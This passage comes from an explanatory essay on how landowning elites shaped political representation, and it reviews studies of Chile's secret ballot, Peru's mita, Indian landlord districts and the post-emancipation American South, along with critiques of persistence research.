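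I find this convincing evidence that white planters didn't act alone, but thirteen votes out of twenty-two suggest a divided group.

Jamaica's assembly gave up its powers under more pressure than most. In October 1865 a crowd marched on the courthouse at Morant Bay. The militia fired on the crowd, which killed the chief magistrate and others. Troops then killed more than 400 people under martial law. Governor Edward Eyre urged the assembly to abolish itself, and it did so before the end of the year. Jamaica's vote book has no record of how members voted on abolishing the assembly, though it records almost all other divisions.

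Riots also broke out shortly before the assemblies in St Vincent and Tobago ended. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a threat of revolt leads the elite to share the vote. Here the elite got rid of elections, probably because it had an option the model leaves out, which was to hand the government to an empire that had its own soldiers and would still protect the elite's property.

Barbados kept its assembly because its white planters were never in danger of losing control of it. Plantations covered about 95 percent of the land, compared with less than half elsewhere, so freed people could rarely buy enough to vote. Mixed-race members never held as much as 15 percent of the seats in the nineteenth century. A count of elected assemblies would make Barbados look like the most democratic of the ten islands in 1880, even though it was the one where land ownership had kept most people from voting.

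### Tenants' votes in Chile

White planters in the Caribbean often won their seats with the votes of their tenants, whose voter registration fees they paid. Landlords in Chile did much the same on a larger scale. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006) describes how landlords registered their inquilinos, the resident workers on the large estates, by teaching them to sign their names, which was enough to pass the literacy test. On election day the landlord went to the polls with his workers. Each party printed its own ballot papers, so a worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper.

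Baland and Robinson also explain why parties bought votes from landlords rather than individual voters. A landlord can't watch every worker all day, so he makes the job good enough that workers are afraid to lose it. Suppose an inquilino family lives on 100 units a year and could expect 70 elsewhere, so eviction would cost it 30. If voting for the left is worth 5 units to the worker, he will give up that vote to keep his home, as long as the landlord can see how he votes. A farmer with his own land has no such job to lose, so a party would have to pay him at least 5 units. The landlord could therefore deliver his workers' votes more cheaply than anyone else could, and trade them for money or favourable laws.

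In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot listing all the parties, which made the vote effectively secret. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 communes, the smallest administrative districts. They split the communes into two equal groups by the number of inquilinos per registered voter.

| Communes | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change (points) |
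|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |

The right, the traditional party of landowners, lost votes everywhere, but lost 14 points more where there were more inquilinos. In the province of Colchagua, its vote share fell from 70 percent to 22.5 percent. In Baland and Robinson's main estimate, the link between inquilinos and right-wing voting was strong in 1957 and had disappeared by 1965.

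Owning a lot of land gave a landlord votes only if many people depended on him for a home and a living. Communes with more of their land in large farms voted more for the right in 1957. But when Baland and Robinson include both large farms and inquilinos in the same calculation, only the inquilinos predict the vote, although that estimate is rather imprecise. In the far north and south, large cattle ranches employed few inquilinos and delivered few votes.

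There are several reasons for caution. The right's average vote share was 41 percent in 1957, 35 percent in 1961 and 17 percent in 1965, so most of its fall came well after the reform, when the new Christian Democratic party was growing quickly. That growth doesn't explain why the right lost more where there were more inquilinos, but the estimates for 1961 are mixed, and in some of them the link between inquilinos and the right's vote had barely weakened by then. The estimated effect is also smaller when each province is allowed its own trend. In a simple comparison without adjustments, the link shrinks by almost three-quarters but doesn't vanish.

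The electorate also grew, from an average of 2,876 votes per commune in 1957 to 7,248 in 1965, and nobody knows how many of the new voters were inquilinos. If few were, the inquilinos' votes would have mattered less even if landlords still controlled them. Baland and Robinson tried six sets of assumptions about registration and acknowledge that they have no simple answer. But the number of right-wing votes in the central valley fell while the electorate grew, and new voters alone could not have caused that.

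Land prices provide separate evidence. If an estate came with votes to sell, its price should have fallen when the landlord lost control of them. In a later study, Baland and Robinson estimate that political benefits made up 25 percent of the value of land in Chile before 1958. The published version reports that prices fell by about 26 percent where ties between landlords and inquilinos were strongest, according to the abstract reproduced in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*. But part of the fall may have occurred because buyers expected free rural voters to elect a government that would break up the estates.

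The landlords did not choose this reform. Baland and Robinson think the most likely explanation is that President Carlos Ibáñez, a populist and former dictator, wanted to disrupt the existing parties and may have promised the reform to left-wing allies. The reform did not immediately help the left. The conservative Jorge Alessandri won the presidency later in 1958 by 33,416 votes, fewer than the 41,304 that went to a defrocked left-wing priest.

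Chile is only one case. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, ask whether secret ballots ended electoral fraud or arrived just as economic development was ending it anyway. Emmenegger and Thoma write in *The Secret Ballot, Landholding Inequality, and Popular Support for Suffrage Extension* that there is surprisingly little evidence on whether secret ballots work. They study four Swiss referendums, held between 1866 and 1877, on giving the vote to the fifth of men who still lacked it. Narrow majorities rejected the change each time, and opposition was strongest where a few people owned most of the land.

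### Estates and disputed elections in Germany

Prussia elected its own lower house by the three-class system, but from 1871 nearly all men over 25 could vote for the German national parliament, the Reichstag. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, supported this partly because he expected landlords to control enough rural voters to offset the workers in the cities. The ballot was secret by law, but voters got their ballot papers from the candidates or their agents, and an estate worker might find that only the landlord's candidate had supplied any. The Reichstag did not require envelopes and voting booths until 1903.

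Losing candidates could ask the German Reichstag to investigate an election, and it kept extensive records of these disputes. Ziblatt (2009), in *Shaping Democratic Practice and the Causes of Electoral Fraud*, used them to study where and why people alleged misconduct in elections for more than 5,000 seats between 1871 and 1912. Disputes were significantly more common in districts with more unequal landholding. Most researchers had attributed electoral fraud to close competition between parties. Ziblatt concludes that inequality can undermine democratic institutions even when their formal rules are fair.

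The main difficulty is that an election was disputed only if someone filed a complaint. Where a landlord's control was complete, there might have been no opposition candidate to object and no witness willing to testify. Such districts would appear free of misconduct in these records, so Ziblatt's figures could understate the effect of large estates. They could also overstate it if parties sent their lawyers mainly to districts already notorious for landlord influence.

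State employees, as well as landlords, put pressure on voters. Mares (2015), in *The Production of Irregularities during Elections*, analyses almost the same disputes and treats state employees and private employers as the two main groups responsible for the pressure. A policeman or district official could also threaten a voter's livelihood, and his power came from his office.

Prussia's own elections remained less democratic, and voters announced their choices aloud. Shortly before the First World War, the lower house defeated a bill to democratize the franchise. Members from districts with very unequal landholding were more likely to oppose it, even allowing for income inequality, though party competition also affected their votes. *Labor Scarcity, Rural Inequality, and Electoral Reforms* re-examines this explanation using votes on Prussian reform bills from 1872 onwards, and considers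 labour shortages alongside land. A landlord who is short of workers may hesitate to evict one over a vote.

Relying on landlords may eventually have hurt the conservatives. Charnysh and Ziblatt (2017), in *History of Electoral Intimidation and Democratic Stability*, find that the Nazis won more votes in 1930–32 in districts with more election irregularities before 1912. They suggest that the Conservative Party had used manipulation instead of building a proper party organisation, which left its successor weak when the economy collapsed. This is a correlation across districts, which may have differed in many other ways.

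### Fear and agreement

A comparison between countries would put an inquilino in Colchagua and a small farmer in Mississippi in the same category, since both could vote and both helped elect large landowners. Their reasons probably differed. The inquilino could lose his home, while many Mississippi farmers owned their land and could not be evicted. A secret ballot can help distinguish the two cases, because it should change the vote of someone who fears his landlord but not the vote of someone who agrees with him.

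No southern state introduced an effectively secret ballot before the Civil War, and Virginians voted aloud, so this test can't be applied to the planters. Some small farmers who weren't a planter's tenants still depended on him to gin their cotton or lend them money, and could have feared him for that reason. In the Caribbean, a secret ballot would not have protected voters from the men they elected, who could vote openly for lower wages and then abolish the next election.

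## Statistical studies of lasting effects

In Chile, the link between resident estate workers and right-wing votes disappeared within about seven years of the secret ballot's introduction. Other researchers test whether places that once had large estates, slavery or forced labour still differ from similar places generations after the institution ended. They call such lasting effects persistence. Nunn's comparison of slavery in 1750 with income in 2000 is one such study.

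The main difficulty is that governments and landowners didn't choose places at random. If villages that once supplied forced labour are poor today, forced labour may have made them poor, or officials may have picked villages that were already poor. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which historical accidents put similar places under different rules.

### A border in the Andes

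From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish authorities in Peru and Bolivia ran a labour draft, the mita, that made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The draft applied to every community inside a fixed area and to none outside it.

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the mita boundary. Officials had chosen the area subject to the draft by altitude and distance from the mines, so much of the boundary follows the steep side of the Andes, where the land and the people change abruptly. Dell used only a section that crosses the highlands of southern Peru, where altitude is about the same on both sides. Taxes were also about the same on both sides in the 1570s, just before the draft began, when Spanish inspectors set them according to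 what they thought each district could pay.

Her calculation has this form:

outcome = a + γ × mita + f(location) + other known differences + chance

The mita term is 1 for districts inside the old draft area and 0 for those outside it. The function f(location) captures gradual change across the map, and γ is the jump at the boundary. Suppose households get steadily richer towards the north, by 1 percent every 10 kilometres. If a village just inside the draft area were 26 percent poorer than one outside it, 10 kilometres to the north, the method would attribute about 1 point of the gap to location and the other 25 to the mita.

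Dell estimates that households in former mita districts consumed about 25 percent less in 2001, nearly two centuries after the draft ended. The estimate uses a survey of 1,478 households in 71 districts within 100 kilometres of the mita boundary. In a census of the heights of about 159,000 schoolchildren in 289 districts, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common in the mita districts, against an average of 40 percent in the region. The result for children is firmer, because the gap in consumption stays about as large but is no longer statistically significant when Dell controls flexibly for both latitude and longitude.

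The comparison also assumes that people didn't choose which side of the boundary to live on, but some did. In parish records from 1689, about 53 percent of people in the non-mita districts had ancestors whom the state had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in the mita districts. This suggests that many families fled the draft. If healthier or more skilled people were more likely to leave, their departure may explain part of today's gap.

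### Landowners compared with a labour draft

Large estates grew up mainly outside the draft area. Landlords competed with the mines for workers, so colonial officials discouraged haciendas in mita districts and protected communal land there. In 1689 mita districts had an average of one hacienda each, about eleven fewer than Dell estimates they would have had without the draft. Around 1845 the share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was still about 20 percentage points lower in mita districts than outside them.

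The non-mita districts, which had the landlords, are now better off. They also have more regional roads, and paved roads reach 40 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of mita districts. Dell argues that established landowners used their secure property and political connections to get roads built that small farmers still use. The landlords also shielded their workers from the labor draft. Communities inside the mita area lost legal protection of their communal land soon after the mita ended, and the new republic gave them no enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners then took much of that land through the courts or by force, and peasant rebellions followed.

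Dell concludes that Engerman and Sokoloff make the wrong comparison for Peru. They compare communities under large landlords with small farmers who had secure land and the vote, as in parts of North America. But a Peruvian community without a landlord faced a state that took its men and, later, let others take its land.

This evidence on estates is weaker than the evidence on the mita, because the two sides of the border differed in the draft as well as in their estates. Among the non-mita districts, consumption in 2001 was only about 0.4 percent higher in those that had 10 percent more haciendas per person in 1689, a difference that could be due to chance. Peru also broke up the haciendas in the 1970s. By 1994, 20 percent of household heads on the non-mita side had received land through this reform, compared with 9 percent on the mita side, and land was more equally divided on the non-mita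 side. Some of the hacienda districts' advantage may therefore come from the breakup of the estates.

### Landlord districts in India

British officials in India raised most of their revenue from a land tax. In some districts a landlord owed the tax for whole villages. He could set what the peasants paid and evict them, and he kept whatever remained after paying the British. Elsewhere the British collected the tax directly from individual cultivators or village bodies.

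*History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compared these districts after independence, using farm data for 1956 to 1987. Indian states had abolished the landlords' position by then, mostly in the early 1950s. In districts that had not had landlords, wheat yields were 23 percent higher and infant mortality was 40 percent lower.

The choice of system often depended on who won an argument. In Madras, the official Thomas Munro claimed that collecting revenue directly from cultivators would raise output and matched ancient custom. The Board of Revenue made the same claims for collecting it through landlords. The Board won at first, but Munro then went to London, persuaded the directors of the East India Company, and had the province switched to his system after 1820. Most areas that the British took over between 1820 and 1856 got systems without landlords. After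 the mutiny of 1857, officials gave land back to the landlords of Oudh because they wanted powerful allies.

Banerjee and Iyer's instrument, drawn from this history, is whether the British took over a district's revenue between 1820 and 1856. A takeover in those years affected which system the district got, and they assume it affects modern farming in no other way. They control separately for the length of British rule. The resulting estimate agrees with the simple comparison, as does one using only 35 neighbouring districts.

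The gap between landlord and non-landlord districts grew fastest between 1965 and 1980, when the government was investing heavily in the countryside. States with more landlord districts spent less on development. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that landlord rule left class resentment that distorted politics even after the landlords had lost their legal position. In their account, poor villagers put their political effort into taking land from the rich, the rich put theirs into stopping them, and neither group pressed the state hard for schools, water or electricity.

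Broadstreet's *Colonial Institutions and Long-run Development in India* points out that Banerjee and Iyer suggest this path without testing it. *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenancy* (2025) provides some support for it. Households in former landlord districts have narrower social networks, belong to fewer community organisations, are less inclined to solve local problems together and are more likely to be victims of crime. These findings are consistent with landlords having damaged trust, though poor public services could have had the same effect.

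Other researchers disagree about the timing and the cause. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, find that the areas without landlords were already doing better before independence, whereas Banerjee and Iyer found no such gap in their earlier data. If Kapur and Kim are right, the politics of independent India can't be the whole explanation. Lee (2017) finds that land tenure alone is a surprisingly weak predictor of farming success and that the capacity of the colonial state matters more. Where landlords collected the tax, the colonial government had little or no presence in the villages.

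### Landowners and mayors in Colombia

Land and political power usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them harms a place. Acemoglu, Bautista and colleagues (2007), in *Economic and Political Inequality in Development*, measured them separately for the municipalities of Cundinamarca, the region around Bogotá. They calculated a Gini coefficient for land in each municipality from the 1879 and 1890 land censuses, which list each landowner and the value of their land. They also collected the names of mayors from 1875 to 1895 and built an index that is high where the office stayed among a few men.

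Municipalities with more unequal land ownership had higher school enrolment, less poverty and more urban populations a century later. Land inequality alone accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in these outcomes. Municipalities where few men held the mayor's office did worse. The office was shared more widely where land ownership was more concentrated.

The researchers think that rich landowners kept politicians in check. Mayors in Cundinamarca controlled the local police and had great influence over land disputes, so they could evict settlers and favour their friends. A man who stayed in politics for four years tripled the value of his land compared with other landowners. Politicians were also more likely to acquire land than landowners were to become politicians. People in Cundinamarca therefore seem to have used power to gain wealth more often than the reverse.

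The usual Gini coefficient compares landowners only with each other. When the analysis also includes a Gini coefficient that counts landless families as owning nothing, inequality among owners still goes with better outcomes, while overall inequality makes little difference. This suggests that places did better because a few owners were strong enough to stand up to a mayor.

However, the index of political concentration is a doubtful measure of who held power, because governors, not voters, appointed the mayors. Rufino Gutiérrez, an official who toured the region in 1886 and 1887, wrote that few mayors were important landowners but that the big landowners used their influence to get friendly men appointed. If landlords in a municipality got a new mayor appointed every year, the index would score it as more equal than Suesca, where one man, Rafael Olaya, was mayor from 1871 to 1883, even if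 its ordinary people had no more say than Suesca's.

### Schools and attitudes in the United States

Across US states the pattern runs the other way. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that states with more unequal landownership in 1860 had lower school enrolment in 1870, and still did in 1950. *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2009) offers an explanation. Factory owners benefit from public schools because industry needs educated workers. Landowners gain less from field hands who can read, and schooling makes it easier for those workers to leave for the towns, so landowners have a reason to oppose school taxes until they earn enough from industry to favour them. The paper reports that concentrated landownership reduced state spending on education in the early twentieth century.

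This is a claim about political power, since landowners can hold down school spending only if they influence the legislature. But the test compares land concentration with school budgets and includes no data on who voted, lobbied or served in the legislature. Many of the states with the most concentrated land ownership were in the South, which had taken the vote from most Black citizens by then. That exclusion could explain low school spending there, regardless of who owned the land. Acemoglu and his co-authors make the same point about the nineteenth-century figures.

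In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) compare Southern counties by the share of people enslaved in 1860. White people who now live in counties where that share was high are more likely to identify as Republicans, oppose affirmative action and express racial resentment. They find that this pattern can't be explained simply by white people being more hostile where many Black people live today. They argue instead that after emancipation, white Southerners had political and economic reasons to reinforce racist norms in order to control freed people, and that parents passed these attitudes on. Bateman and Schickler (2023) have since reopened the question of whether emancipation was the turning point.

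The enslaved share of a county's population does not measure how concentrated slave ownership was. A county with many small slaveholders could have the same share as one with a few large planters. The study therefore suggests that slavery had a lasting effect on politics, but it is not evidence that concentrated ownership did.

### Which results are about political power

The results from Peru and India seem to conflict because the landlords' districts are compared with different alternatives. In Peru, the alternative was a state that forced men to work in the mines. In India, it was often a written agreement between a cultivator and a government that broadly kept its word. Landlords look better than the first alternative but worse than the second. Acemoglu and his co-authors similarly expect landed elites to be useful where little restrains politicians, as in nineteenth-century Colombia,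 and to capture politics where institutions are stronger, as in the United States. However, they developed this idea partly to explain their own results, and they admit that the US South could belong in either group.

The studies also measure different things, and few of these are close to political representation:

| Study | Main result | What it measures about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Landlord districts better off than those under the draft | Which districts got roads |
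| Banerjee and Iyer | Landlord districts worse off | Public spending on development |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Unequal land goes with better outcomes, concentrated office with worse | How long the same men stayed mayor |
| Galor and colleagues | Concentrated land lowers school spending | State school budgets |
| Acharya and colleagues | More slavery goes with more conservative racial views | Party and opinions of white residents |

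None of the five studies tests whether concentrated ownership in the past leaves people today with less say in government. Dell, like Banerjee and Iyer, mainly studies living standards and offers political explanations for why the gaps lasted only as hypotheses. Galor and his co-authors study a decision that legislatures make, but they infer the landowners' influence over it. Acharya and his co-authors come closest to modern politics, but a county with conservative voters can still have fair elections.

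### Why neighbouring places can mislead

The most damaging criticism is that these results may be less certain than they appear. Nearby places resemble each other because they share a climate, a history and a job market, so 1,000 counties provide much less independent information than 1,000 unrelated places would. A study that treats the counties as unrelated will often find a strong link between two things that merely happen to have similar geographic patterns.

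The economist Morgan Kelly raised this problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), which tested 27 published studies against artificial map data. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

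Conley and Kelly (2024) extended the work in a paper with the same title as the 2019 one. They placed 250 imaginary towns at random and gave each town two unrelated numbers, both similar to those of nearby towns. A standard test should find a false link between the two numbers about 5 percent of the time, but it found one 38 percent of the time. With this much similarity between neighbours, 250 towns provide about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would.

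They then re-tested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They added terms that capture broad geographic patterns, and estimated the remaining uncertainty by dividing the map into a few large blocks, usually four. Only 2 of the 30 results stayed significant at the 5 percent level. In the original papers, most had a p-value of about 0.001 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about once in a thousand times or less.

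Two of the five studies described here were in that group. For Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, the p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.20. For Dell, it rose from 0.001 to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the number of blocks. Conley and Kelly re-tested only Dell's estimate of household consumption, not her results for children's growth, haciendas or roads. The consumption estimate was already uncertain in her most flexible version.

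The same worry applies to the other three. All the districts of Bihar and West Bengal in Banerjee and Iyer's data had landlords, and none in Gujarat or Karnataka did, so their comparison is partly one between eastern and western India. Comparing 35 neighbouring districts reduces this problem, but the sample is small. In Cundinamarca, the municipalities with unequal land were mostly in the centre of the region, near the national capital, and that location could have made them richer for many reasons. The researchers allow for geography, but that may not capture every effect of being close to Bogotá. The results of Galor and his co-authors may partly reflect the divide between North and South.

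There are good replies to this criticism. With four large blocks, a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to pass instead of the usual 2, so a real effect of moderate size may well fail. Conley and Kelly re-tested only one calculation from each paper, and they stress that they are not trying to disprove any particular study. They conclude that the effects might be as large as claimed or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". The published figures for slavery's effect on present attitudes and the mita's effect on present consumption are therefore much less certain than they look, but the effects may still be real.

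### The years in between

Historians have also criticised what Gareth Austin, an economic historian of Africa, called the "compression of history", in which a study connects an old institution to a modern outcome and passes over the centuries between them. In Peru, those centuries included independence, the loss of communal land, rebellions and a land reform, any of which might affect a family's income today more than the mita did.

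The better studies partly answer this by looking at dates in between. Dell's figures on haciendas for 1689, about 1845 and 1940 show the gap between the two sides narrowing. She also finds that mita districts had lower literacy in 1876 and less schooling in 1940, but finds only weak evidence of a difference in schooling now. Some effects of an institution may fade while others last.

Intermediate dates can also raise new questions. In Cundinamarca, nineteenth-century land inequality is associated with higher school enrolment in 1993 but not with literacy in 1937. If landowners had been keeping mayors honest since the 1880s, one might expect better schooling by 1937. In India, the gap that Banerjee and Iyer found widens most about fifteen years after the landlords lost their legal position. This fits their account of competition for public money, but it also fits Lee's view that the state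 was weaker in some districts.

Data on districts also can't show whether the same families kept their position. If a district stays poor or unequal for a century, its leading families may have passed down their land and influence, or new families may have replaced them. Some researchers have therefore followed people instead, including slaveholding families after 1865.

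## Emancipation, revolution and land reform

Several groups of owners have lost much of their capital through war, revolution or law. The best documented are slaveholding families in the American South, who lost their most valuable property within about four years and whom researchers can follow afterwards in census records. What happened to ordinary people's political rights varied widely from case to case, depending in large part on who enforced the change and for how long.

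### What emancipation took and what it left

In 1860 about half of all Southern wealth consisted of enslaved people. Ager and colleagues put their market value at $2.7 billion, more than half of a year's national output. Emancipation wiped out this wealth, and outside Washington, D.C., the government paid the owners nothing. Britain had paid slaveholders in its empire £20 million in the 1830s. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

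The planters kept their land, although its price had fallen by 60 percent in the main cotton states by 1870. Freed people had some reason to expect a share of it. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside a strip of coast from South Carolina to Florida for them, in plots of up to 40 acres, and about 40,000 people settled there. President Andrew Johnson at first talked of confiscating the large estates, but later that year he pardoned most of the owners and had the army give the land back. Thaddeus Stevens, a leading Republican in the House, wanted to seize the estates of the richest Southerners, but Congress would not agree, and by 1866 the chance of redistribution had gone. Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2026) point out in *Was freedom road a dead end?* that the people in charge of Reconstruction believed in private property and contract.

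Freed people still had some bargaining power because planters needed them for the harvest. Many refused to work in gangs under an overseer. The compromise was sharecropping, in which a family farmed its own plot and gave the landlord a large part of the crop, often half. Sharecropping cost planters more than slavery had, so they got states to pass vagrancy laws, which let police arrest people without a job, and enticement laws, which punished employers who hired away other employers' workers.

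### Black voters and office-holders

Texas elected a legislature in 1866, before Congress imposed conditions on the defeated states. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2022), in *The Long Shadow of Slavery*, recount that the legislature included so many former Confederate officers that people called it the "Bloody Eleventh". Its members voted 70 to 5 against the Fourteenth Amendment, which made freed people citizens. They also barred Black Texans from voting and from testifying against white people in court.

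In 1867, Congress put the South under military command and refused to readmit any state that did not let men of all races vote. Black men registered in great numbers. In the 1876 presidential election, the last of the period, 75 percent of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and 78 percent in South Carolina, according to *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012).

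Black men also won office. In 1868, 74 of the 128 members of South Carolina's lower house were Black. *Who Built America?* reports historians' estimates of as many as 2,000 Black office-holders across the South, including 16 members of Congress. More than 300 sat in state legislatures or Congress in 1872, a number the South did not reach again for over a century, according to History News Network's *How the Black Vote Became a Monolith*. The new governments taxed property to pay for public schools, often building a school system from nothing. By 1888 the South had 15,000 Black schoolteachers.

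The army protected these voters but never had enough soldiers to do so everywhere. About 20,000 occupied ten states at the start. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* counts roughly 200 army posts in 1871 and 70 in 1876, and explains that most closed because Congress kept shrinking the army. Some counties therefore had soldiers nearby at one election and none at the next. Counties with a garrison were more likely to elect Black legislators.

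Chacon and Jensen (2019), in *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, find that occupied counties also had fewer political murders by white supremacist groups. Taxes were higher there during the occupation and fell further than elsewhere after the troops left. Because commanders didn't place garrisons at random, this later fall is the best evidence of the troops' effect, since it compares the same counties with and without protection. It also suggests that planters kept their de facto power after emancipation and that the soldiers had been restraining it.

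### From 1877 to disfranchisement

In most Southern states the Democratic Party, which represented the landowners, had returned to power before the last troops withdrew. Texas held its 1873 election with neither the army nor the state police at the polls. Black turnout fell, and Democrats won the governorship and kept the legislature. Over the next few years they cut the state's power to tax, dismantled most of its school system and strengthened landlords' claims on tenants' crops. Elsewhere the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorised Republican voters. Rutherford Hayes became president after the disputed 1876 election and ordered soldiers to stop guarding the statehouses in Louisiana and South Carolina. The last Republican state governments then fell.

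Black voting continued for about twenty years after 1877, though many histories treat that year as its end. Federal prosecutors kept bringing election fraud cases into the 1890s. Parties opposed to the Democrats won between a third and a half of the vote for governor in several states in the 1880s. George Henry White, a Black Republican from North Carolina, served in Congress until 1901. Where Black men could still vote, even hostile politicians had to offer some of them jobs or schools.

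This competition gave Democrats a motive to change the law, since an alliance of Black voters and poor white farmers could have beaten them. The national government's retreat from supervising elections made the change possible. In 1890 a bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate, and in 1894 Congress repealed much of the existing law on the subject. Mississippi rewrote its constitution in 1890, and South Carolina, Louisiana, North Carolina, Alabama, Virginia, Texas and Georgia followed with new constitutions or amendments by 1908.

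The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race, so the new voting rules did not mention race. Poll taxes were at most two dollars, but sharecroppers had little cash, and they often had to pay six to nine months before the election and keep the receipt. In some states, unpaid taxes from earlier years accumulated. Literacy tests required voters to read, and sometimes write out, part of a constitution to the satisfaction of a white registrar.

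These measures kept nearly all Black men off the voter rolls. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896, before its new constitution, but only 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. White registration there also fell, from about 164,000 to 125,000 by 1900. In Mississippi, 8,615 Black men were registered in 1892, out of about 147,000 of voting age. Alabama had about 181,000 Black men of voting age in 1900 and registered roughly 3,000 under its 1901 constitution.

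The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that disfranchising laws such as poll taxes and literacy tests merely confirmed what violence and fraud had already done. Naidu tests this by comparing adjacent counties on opposite sides of state borders, since neighbouring states adopted the laws in different years. Such counties usually grew the same crops on the same soil, and their white residents probably held much the same views about race. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut total turnout by 8 to 22 percent, so the laws suppressed a good deal of voting that violence and fraud had not.

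Naidu also estimates that losing the vote reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent in counties that adopted the laws, with no clear change in white schools. About 4 percent of the Black population left these counties. The price of farmland rose by 3.5 percent, although fewer workers would normally make land less valuable.

Naidu uses land prices to estimate what landowners gained from these changes, because buyers pay more for land when they expect more profit from it. He uses migration to estimate what workers lost, because workers leave when life gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 percent wage cut would drive away 3 percent of workers. If disfranchisement drove away 4 percent, it was as bad for them as a wage cut of about 13 percent. Using his actual estimates, Naidu finds that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of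 their annual income and landowners gained 12 percent. Poor white people gained little.

These figures cover only twelve states, many of which passed segregation laws at about the same time, so those laws may have caused part of the loss. But the rise in land prices would be hard to explain if landowners had not benefited.

Planters were not solely responsible for these changes. Several states put them to a popular vote, and Gray and Jenkins (2024) note that most accounts blame Democratic politicians and overlook the voters' part. Some of the reported results are not believable. Alabama's official count in 1901 was 108,613 for the new constitution and 81,734 against. The plantation counties of the Black Belt, where most adult men were Black, reported 36,224 votes for it and 5,471 against, while the rest of the state voted against it. Either thousands of Black men voted to disfranchise themselves,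 or local officials invented or stole their votes.

The exclusion lasted about two generations. In 1964, 16 of the roughly 29,000 elected officials in the eleven former Confederate states were Black, according to The American Prospect (2001).

Some gains from Reconstruction survived. Frieden and colleagues compare counties by how many federal troops they had and whether the Freedmen's Bureau, which helped former slaves, had an office there. In counties with a stronger federal presence, Black families in the early twentieth century were more likely to own farms and homes, less likely to be sharecroppers and better represented in well-paid jobs. The researchers suggest this is because Black voters had secured higher property taxes and better schools, and the education people received could not be taken away. Their measure of troop strength includes how easily soldiers could reach a county by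 rail, so better transport might explain some of the difference. The effects were weaker in cotton counties, where planters remained strongest.

### The slaveholders' sons and grandsons

To find out whether families recovered from the loss of their slaves, Ager and colleagues compared them with families that had been equally rich but held other assets. The censuses of 1860 and 1870 recorded wealth, so they could match men who were equally wealthy in 1860 and see who had lost more by 1870. Because they could link only some men directly to the list of slaveholders, they also used surnames. In a county where most Barksdales owned many slaves and most Bentleys owned few, a rich Barksdale probably had more of his money in slaves than an equally rich Bentley.

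"The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock: White Southerners after the Civil War" estimates that by 1870 a former slaveholder had about 38 percent less wealth than a man who had been equally rich before the war but had owned no slaves. Yet the slaveholders' sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of those men by 1900, and the grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. A 2019 version of the study found that the grandsons had overtaken their peers in education and white-collar work.

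Family money can't explain why the sons recovered, because their fathers had lost it. Skill at running a plantation is also an unlikely explanation, because the sons of small slaveholders recovered as well as those of large ones, in towns as well as on farms. Ager and colleagues think family connections mattered more. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less. In North Carolina, more than 60 percent of the owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families.

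The recovery was relative, though. The South stayed poorer than the North, and even the grandsons of rich Southerners were still somewhat behind those of equally rich Northerners in 1940. The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so the researchers had to estimate it from each man's occupation and county, which could hide differences between farmers in the same county. The comparison also leaves out poorer people, so it shows that former slaveholders regained their place among rich white Southerners but doesn't directly measure the gap between them and the people they had enslaved.

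To see whether these families also kept their political power, Bellani and colleagues traced members of the Texas legislature between 1860 and 1900 back to the 1860 census and found records for about three-quarters of them. They counted a man as coming from a slaveholding background if he, his father or his grandfather had owned slaves.

During the Civil War, the great majority of Texas legislators came from slave-owning families. Their share dropped sharply in the legislature elected in 1869, the only one Texans chose under military Reconstruction, but returned to about 60 percent in the next. It then declined by only 0.3 percentage points a year. Former slave owners and their sons held more than half the seats until the late 1890s, nearly twice their share of Texas families in 1860. Men from planter families held 11.5 percent of seats in 1900, almost the same as in 1861, although fewer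 than 3 percent of families had been planters.

Legislators' family background also affected how they voted. In 1899 the Texas legislature considered two poll tax proposals, both from members of slaveholding families. Legislators from planter families were about 37 percentage points more likely than others to vote in favour, and the gap was nearly as large after accounting for party. Only 94 recorded votes are available, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The proposals failed that year, but the state adopted a poll tax in 1902.

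As before the war, some of this overrepresentation reflects the wealth of the men who became legislators. Differences between counties are more telling. Counties that grew more cotton, and those where the biggest landowners had kept their position through the 1860s, elected more men from slaveholding families. Counties that had elected Black officials during Reconstruction later elected fewer such men, at least after accounting for cotton and land. The planters' political power therefore seems to have depended on the land that Congress had let them keep.

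That is close to what the persistence theory predicts when a reform changes the law but leaves the same people with the same source of income. Nobody can test whether taking the planters' land would have led to a different outcome, because no Southern state did so.
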